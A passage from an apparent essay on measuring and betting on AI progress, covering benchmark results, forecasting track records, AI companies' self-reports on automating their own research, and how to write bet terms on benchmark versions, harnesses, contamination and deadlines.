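The exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that both scores could be accurate for the same AI. The scores also differ because many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D design, whereas much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle better. The GDPval tasks also come with everything needed to do them, so the AI does not have to find out what the client wants.

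The grading also tends to make scores higher on GDPval than on the freelance projects. An AI gets credit on GDPval if a judge prefers its report to the expert's, even if both have faults. In the freelance projects, one corrupted file or missing scene can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

For a bet on when AI will replace freelancers, the Remote Labor Index is clearly the better choice because it measures whether a client could use the finished work. But the index could stay near zero for years and then climb quickly, in which case a bettor who extrapolated the early scores in a straight line would badly underestimate later ones. For example, if an AI's chance of success on each of a project's five stages rose from 48% to 80%, its success rate on whole projects would rise from 2.5% to 33%. Both measures require someone to pay human judges each time a new model appears, and a bet can't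 be settled if that funding stops.

### What programmers produce with AI

Other researchers measure what happens when people use AI in their jobs, instead of using tests. Programming is the easiest job to study because software projects record every change. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of code changes each developer authored had reached 2.09 times its baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

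The studies do not contradict each other, because He and colleagues counted changes, which are an early stage of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If coding takes up a share *f* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If *f* is 36%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3, the same as the observed increase in releases. With the same *f*, releases would rise by only 56% even if AI wrote all the code instantly. The 36% is an assumption, and teams may also have used AI to write more code per release instead of releasing more often.

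Someone who bet that AI would double programmers' output by 2026 could win if output meant the number of changes and lose if it meant the number of releases. The number of changes is also easier to inflate, because a programmer can split one change into two. Releases are closer to what customers receive, and bettors could count them in public code repositories without waiting for another study. But much commercial software is not public, and companies choose release dates partly for marketing reasons.

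Cunningham's favourite measure is how efficiently the best technology turns inputs into results, for example the number of transistors on a chip, the corn yield of a field or how far software can compress a file. Many of these have improved at regular rates for decades, and he expects them to improve faster once AI becomes useful. They would also change before employment does. They would make a good test of takeoff, since only people who expect a slow takeoff have to predict a visible break in such trends well before AGI. Current data is hard to find, though. One of the collections he cites covers 53 technologies but stops in 2013.

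### What AI companies report about themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these figures:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

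Agents' success rate varies a lot with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the software that serves models to users.

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and 80% is far outside the data. But the result agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI's horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google is much shorter than forecasts based on METR's tests imply, and finds that the horizon at 80% success has been growing much more slowly.

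Naam is probably right about the growth, but part of the difference in level may come from whose time is measured. A work week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, METR's experiment with contractors suggests that outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long for the same tasks, or 11 to 40 hours. The two horizons could then describe nearly the same ability.

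Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimates that improvement in Anthropic's models has sped up roughly twofold, and it attributes about 80% of that acceleration to AI.

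An AI company that reports on its own automation chooses how to define it, which tasks to include and when to publish. A high figure can impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing while METR was looking at its data. But a high figure can also be inconvenient if it suggests that the company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the findings already crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The reported figure could therefore be biased up or down, and outsiders have no good way to correct for it.

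An outside evaluator can help only as much as the company allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

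Two outsiders can still bet on a company's published figure if both accept it as it stands. An employee should not take either side, because he may have seen next month's figure or even helped produce it. This is unfortunate, because few measures distinguish the two views of takeoff so well. A steady rise in AI's share of AI research for years before AGI would fit Christiano's view much better than Yudkowsky's.

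### Newman's list of indicators

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote out the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could argue for, then looked for early differences between them to use as indicators. He counts a system as AGI only if it can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

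On his slow path, AI becomes excellent at tidy problems with clear answers but handles little else. By 2035 it is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. On the fast path, AI generates its own training data and does more and more of the research, and a few breakthroughs let it learn continuously and cope with messy work. Even on that path, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. The suggestions in the right-hand column below for settling bets on each indicator are not part of his list.

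| Indicator | What the fast path would look like | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Steady gains, perhaps superhuman scores on very hard tests | Published scores |
| Questions without clear answers | Methods that work for mathematics also work here | Human judges |
| Work outside a chat window | AI drafts a marketing campaign from a company's own files | Human judges |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, and more resistance to trickery | Agreed tests with new attacks |
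| Agents | Wide use of AI that pursues goals for hours on the open internet | Surveys |
| Long tasks in real use | Users find longer and longer tasks worth the wait and the cost | Usage data from AI companies |
| Adoption | AI fits itself into a workplace as a new employee would | Surveys |
| Larger models | A bigger model that improves on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 did | A panel |
| Data centres | Spending keeps growing geometrically | Company accounts |
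| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as the first reasoning models | A panel |

Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026 if the fast path was right. Only a few items come with a number, so the list is better suited to revising a forecast than to settling a bet. It does guard against reading too much into a single benchmark. Reasoning scores have risen enormously, but METR's judgement tasks suggest that the second item on the list is lagging, which is the gap we would expect on the slow path.

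*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* offers firmer numbers for some of the same differences. It proposes a bet on whether AI will earn more than $100,000 a year per H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2027, up from about $10,000 when the paper was written. The H100 will be an old chip by then, so its earnings could stay low while newer chips earn far more. The paper also proposes checking whether training runs in mid-2027 take a quarter as long as equally large ones 18 months earlier, which would be a sign that AI is improving its own software. A commenter objected that a company could achieve this by using more chips at once.

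Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he left it off the list because he doubted that outsiders could see it. On his slow path, which runs until 2035, AI only doubles the speed at which human researchers work. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also a factor of about two, although it measures how fast the models improve, not how fast people work. Anthropic reached that figure in October 2026. Someone who bet in 2025 on the size of the speed-up, without setting a date, could now cite the same number as evidence for either path.

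## How past forecasts of benchmarks and economic measures turned out

Past forecasts can help a bettor choose among these measures by showing how well people predict each one and in which direction they tend to be wrong. If most forecasters underestimate scores on a benchmark, the odds will favour anyone who bets on a high score. The best record covers 2025. People who follow AI closely predicted that year's benchmark scores fairly well, but they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies had reached by the end of the year. Other groups of forecasters have greatly underestimated benchmark scores.

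### The AI Digest survey on 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest (2025), a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. It found its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and they could skip any question. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch thinks the group probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

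The respondents predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. For each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Measure | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
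|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
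| Combined run rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The last column supports this summary. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the share the forecasters intended, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The figure for OSWorld is less certain because Epoch first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it.

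AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The 30% forecast was a mild miss, since events with a 30% chance happen almost a third of the time. Nobody could settle the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category when it rewrote its rating system in April 2025.

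### Why the benchmark forecasts look so accurate

The median FrontierMath forecast was less than one point from the outcome, but only because two errors largely cancelled out when AI Digest pooled the answers. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before this announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. If the survey had closed a month earlier, forecasters would have badly underestimated AI on this question.

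The respondents who answered later also read too much into o3. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, but the question depended on Epoch's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 19%. Epoch's analyst made a similar mistake. He thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but the difficulty levels turned out not to separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't.

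The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents assumed the tasks would be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would draw scrutiny. AI Digest had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%, when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

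Respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. They argued that developers trained models specifically for the benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly after passing 50%. Epoch considers those arguments broadly right and draws no strong lesson from the error. But all the models Epoch had tested solved 87% of the problems between them, so a score of 88% would have required a single model to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

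The outcomes also contain some noise. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. Some respondents also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, which suggests they had not looked at how the test works.

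### Where the revenue forecast went wrong

The $4.7 billion baseline was also out of date. It included OpenAI's run rate from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent therefore made two errors, which multiply:

- The baseline was too low by a factor of 6.4/4.7 ≈ 1.36.
- The forecast implied growth by a factor of 16/4.7 ≈ 3.4, but revenue grew by a factor of 30.4/6.4 ≈ 4.75, which is 1.4 times as much.

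The outdated baseline and the low growth factor together explain the whole gap (1.36 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9), and each accounts for about half of it. With an up-to-date baseline and the same growth factor, the median forecast would have been about $22 billion, still well short of $30.4 billion.

Some respondents may have predicted the revenue booked during 2025 instead of the run rate in December. Epoch doubts this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to the run rate and only two to revenue for the whole year. Anyone who multiplied the baseline by a growth factor would have reached the same answer under either reading.

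Revenue missed its forecast by a factor of two and Cybench by 20 percentage points, and these misses are easier to compare when converted into time. If revenue grew at a constant rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, it passed the median forecast of $16 billion in early August, about five months early. If the best Cybench score rose in a straight line from 45% to 82%, it passed the forecast of 62% in mid-June, more than six months early. OSWorld scores would have passed their forecast in late September, while SWE-bench scores had not reached theirs by the end of the year. The benchmark dates are rough because scores jump when a company releases a new model, but the comparison suggests that respondents misjudged the pace of revenue no more than that of Cybench, the benchmark they forecast worst. They were more certain of their revenue forecasts, though, so the outcome fell outside their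 ranges more often.

The error also shrank quickly as news came in. An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), which repeated AI Digest's question, shows a median forecast of $15.7 billion from seven forecasters. By August, 13 forecasters had raised the estimate to $29.9 billion, within 2% of the outcome. The groups are tiny, but their forecasts suggest that someone who followed company reports during the year could correct most of the error well before the deadline.

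### How much the 2025 survey can show

The survey is weaker evidence than its large number of respondents would suggest. Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors, but not a mistake that most respondents share, such as relying on the same outdated baseline. The respondents also all forecast the same year, so if AI companies had hit a technical obstacle in 2025, most of the forecasts would have been too high, however carefully they were made.

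The five benchmarks are not five separate tests either. Epoch notes that the scores tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability, and AI Digest found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to do so on others. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information about forecasters' average error as

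*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the errors in this survey, but at 0.5 the five benchmarks would be worth fewer than two. Revenue is only one question, and the survey had none about output, employment or interest rates. It therefore shows that one group underestimated the income of three companies in one year, which is a long way from showing that people underestimate AI's economic effects in general.

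The respondents had also chosen to take part, and most of them believed in short timelines. Their low revenue forecast is more striking for that reason, since one might expect such people to be too optimistic about everything AI would do that year.

On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and 0.059 respectively, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is negligible compared with the range of scores across the whole leaderboard, about −6 to 2.

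People who expected human-level AI later predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. A year of test scores could hardly separate the two groups, although those with short timelines had tended to give higher forecasts, for instance on FrontierMath. This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project drew, and itself called naive, that the world might be on track for human-level AI in 2030 because the forecasters, whose median date was 2030, were about right on benchmarks.

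### Cotra's scores for her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra registered her answers on 13 December 2024 and came third in the survey. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found her forecasts had been somewhat too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score appeared about a week after her forecast. She had predicted about $17 billion in revenue and said she "completely bombed" that question.

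She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. She felt she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but nobody can check this because she had not written down any clear predictions.

Cotra had misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, which by coincidence came close to her $17 billion forecast. She doesn't accept this as an excuse, because she remembers that she must have multiplied a baseline by a growth factor, but she suspects the baseline was too low. Her growth factor was about 3.8, so a baseline of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of roughly $24 billion, which is only somewhat too low. Both parts of her reversal are therefore weaker than they first appear, though her errors are still in the same directions.

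### Forecasters who expected too little of benchmarks

The conventional wisdom has a good historical basis. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included a question about MATH, the set of competition problems from Barnett's bet. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but Google's Minerva scored just over 50%. Like Barnett, they underestimated progress, even though they could win prize money for accuracy.

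The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a larger group. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years early.

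The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 14% means two solved and 33% means five. At the time of the survey, the best four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts' forecasts were still far too low, but a few lucky or familiar problems could have produced much of the gap, so the score is not good evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks.

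METR had already published a trend for its time horizon when LEAP's panellists forecast it. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, they predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

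Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have meant doubling about every seven months. METR's own estimate in January, for the period since 2023, was 131 days. A panellist who simply extended that trend from the day the survey opened would have predicted about

1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours.

The experts had apparently expected progress to slow markedly. Their median forecast was that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks about a work week long. If it does so with 50% reliability, and the tasks it can do with 80% reliability are four to six times shorter, as METR has usually found, it can already do tasks of about seven to ten hours with 80% reliability.

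LEAP's experts and AI Digest's respondents differ in much more than their benchmark forecasts. Under a demanding definition of AGI, the median LEAP expert expects it in 2050 if it arrives this century. Long timelines probably don't explain the difference in benchmark forecasts, since AI Digest's respondents with longer timelines did no worse than the others. A likelier explanation is that AI Digest's respondents follow these tests closely, while many LEAP panellists know AI from policy, economics or general forecasting. A bettor should find out who produced a published median before using it as the starting point for a bet.

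### How the authors of AI 2027 graded their scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined numerical predictions with a story about what AI would be like. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It concluded that the numbers had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the story was on schedule.

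The numerical results resemble those of the AI Digest survey. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

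The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the authors' 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. To keep these seven from dominating the result, the authors averaged within each category and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The time-horizon forecast also has two possible grades, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed faster growth than the model behind it implied. METR's measurements rose at 66% of the pace in that graph and 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The forecast therefore clearly overestimated progress if judged by the original graph, but slightly underestimated it if judged by the corrected one.

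At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would start about 32 months after publication instead of 21, and end after about 51 months instead of 33. That would move the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on. Within months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI programming agents had improved faster than the authors expected over the previous three to five months.

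The story's better grade may partly reflect easier marking. The authors judged whether their own descriptions "seem correct", and many of these were open to interpretation. For example, they had written that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find many users, which fits 2025 well. They admitted that another passage was already true when they published it. One commenter would have given only a B or B minus for the statement that companies would "frequently" update their models, because the authors never said how often. The story was clearly wrong in putting the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors now estimate that the top American company leads by no more than two months.

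Their scenario for 2026 has the leading company at a revenue run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic had passed $55 billion by July, but investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Revenue was also ahead of the scenario, and valuation behind it, in 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026 and accepted answers until 25 January. The topics again included benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, along with how much AI raises workers' productivity. This last topic may be the hardest to settle because estimates differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found programmers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and an Anthropic staff survey in which the average estimate was 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2 times.

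In January, Cotra published on Planned Obsolescence her numerical forecasts for the end of 2026. She gave a 60% chance that each outcome would fall within its range in the third column.

| Measure | Cotra's median | 60% range | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About a work week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | None given | 167 in September |
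| Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | About $131 billion without xAI |

Her forecast for the index essentially extended the past trend. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives about 169 or 170. This has worked very well so far. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which uses AI Digest's question, expected a higher score. In March they gave only about a 38% chance to a final score below 170.

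Time horizons have grown faster than she expected, and by early March she thought her forecast was clearly too low. AI Digest asked for the doubling time instead of the record. The doubling time is calculated from a line fitted through the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months. In a March copy of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the traders' median is about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 months in recent reports. A fitted line is less sensitive to one odd measurement than a single record. But one trader noted that METR's January revision had raised the time horizons for late 2025, which would make growth during 2026 look slower.

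Revenue has again exceeded the median forecast, though by much less than in 2025. The combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic sped up for almost three years, although forecasters usually assume that a company's growth will slow as it gets bigger. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two companies' combined run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 7.5 in the first months of 2026, when it reached $105 billion.

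But extending the latest rate from August for three more months would have given a forecast that was too high, about $174 billion compared with an actual total of about $131 billion. The comparison is rough because reports disagree about which accounting method OpenAI's August figure used. You and Bye had suggested that the acceleration might be temporary, caused by programming agents becoming good enough for many customers at once, just as ChatGPT had caused an earlier burst of growth.

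Cotra also chose ten tasks for 2026, five that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and estimated that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions, although critics doubted that it could write up a result well enough for a top journal. Claude had finished two Pokémon games, one of them in about 50 hours.

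Progress was slower on practical errands. Cotra had given an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a children's birthday party, from the invitations to the cake, but in August she could not tell whether any system could. AI clearly still could not organise a wedding for 100 guests. She warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

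## Writing the terms, the odds and the payment

Cotra could leave the birthday party question undecided because no money depended on it. Bettors need an answer even if the makers of a test have corrected its questions, changed how they run it or told people to stop using it. All three happened to well-known benchmarks in 2026.

### The exact test and version

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, needed two rounds of corrections within six months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the first, in January 2026. One problem in the hardest tier had a faulty grading program, and another had faulty wording. Epoch regraded or reran the leading models, and GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right. The tier has about 50 problems, so these two were worth roughly four percentage points, enough to decide a close bet.

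In May a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), followed on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the errors affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%. In the hardest tier they affected 19 of 50. If the old version marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on that tier. Someone who bet that AI would stay below 70% on the old version of that tier might have won because of the errors.

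Bettors can keep a benchmark's original rules or adopt later changes. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* fixed its threshold at 85%, even if the organisers changed theirs. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* adopted scoring rules that became more generous after the question opened, because its creator could not apply the old ones without data that was not public. A fair contract would accept corrected questions, since both sides are betting on whether AI can do the mathematics. It would allow easier scoring only if both sides agreed, and it would return the stakes if nobody published scores under the old rules any more.

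### Tools, spending and who runs the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a system scores well by needing few actions compared with people. The result also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model, shows it each new position and decides how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for two harnesses, with the model set to different levels of reasoning effort:

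| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost rounded) | Provider Adapter harness (cost rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had criticized the official harness of the time in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

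A bet on whether AI would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would therefore have two correct answers. ARC Prize treats the harnesses as tests of different questions and reports their scores separately. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies or extending a trend, because every model runs under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for a bet on what AI can do, because customers also get the features it uses. Mixing their scores exaggerates progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

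"Human level" is no clearer as a threshold, so the contract should give a number. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones, because most people use more actions than the scoring rewards.

A spending limit can unexpectedly favor one harness over another. A limit of $20,000 would exclude all of Astra's runs in the Standard harness but allow most of those in the Provider Adapter, including the one that scored 99.9%. Bettors also have to decide which tools to allow. In FrontierMath, models can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds per call. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The human testers had no such help.

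Finally, the clause has to say who must run the test. Traders on Manifold argued about this after someone reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. One trader wanted to rely solely on ARC Prize's leaderboard, because the organisation had said it would not use specialised software. The leaderboard now includes results from both harnesses, so a contract also has to say which one counts.

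### Contamination and tests that lose their makers' support

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were at fault, OpenAI checked the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set (0.276 × 0.594), so a system that always wrote correct code might score only about 84%. The median forecast for 2025 in AI Digest's survey was 88%. To reach that score, a model would have needed to guess what some of the faulty tests required, or to have seen the answers.

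OpenAI also concluded that the tasks and their solutions were increasingly getting into training data. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule against cheating disqualified any model whose training data included some of the test questions. If bettors applied that rule strictly to SWE-bench Verified, perhaps no new model would qualify, and whoever had bet against a high score would win automatically. Without any rule, a model could score highly by memorising the answers. Private questions largely avoid the problem. If the questions are public, the contract can count every result unless the developer or the test's makers have publicly said that the model trained on them. This will let some contaminated results through, but both sides can tell whether the condition applies.

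The contract also needs a fallback in case the first source stops publishing. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but bettors can't move a threshold of 85% from one test to the other because the tasks are different. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is another source of scores for the old test, though it labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so its scores may differ from a developer's by enough to change the result of a close bet. Bettors should rank their sources in advance and cancel the bet if all of them fail.

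Barnett and Besiroglu wrote a good fallback for their item on training runs, so a number was always available. They would take the lowest price from three named cloud companies, or from equivalent services if the names changed. For older runs, they would use either a credible estimate of how fast computing prices had fallen or a fixed rate of 30% a year, whichever favoured the other side.

Some bettors save effort by adopting a question that someone else has written. The engineer in *A bet for Samo Burja* was willing to use a Metaculus question to decide whether AGI had arrived, though one reader found the criteria unclear. Bettors who do this also adopt the question's faults. Copying its text into the contract protects them if Metaculus later edits it.

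### The deadline and the judge

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to combine objects in a picture as instructed. He gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image model five prompts, with ten attempts at each. One prompt asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and another for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

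Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. The terms set a single test date and did not mention winning early. Imagen also would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, a change the original terms did not mention.

Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that organises human ratings of AI, asked ten people to judge each image. Nine accepted the best picture of a robot looking at a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the llama, partly over whether the globe on its rump was a bell. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only one prompt clearly met the terms, and Alexander agreed to wait. In January 2024 Edwin Chen of Surge AI gave the best model two out of five. On the agreed date, OpenAI's 4o got all five right,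 and Gwern confirmed the win after deciding that the basketball counted as red in a picture with a yellow tint.

A deadline clause should therefore state whether a result before the deadline wins at once, and whether the system only has to exist by the deadline or someone must also have tested it and published the result by then. Surge AI judged the models of 2023 in January 2024, too late for a contract that required publication by the end of 2023. Allowing two or three months for testing avoids most disputes of this kind.

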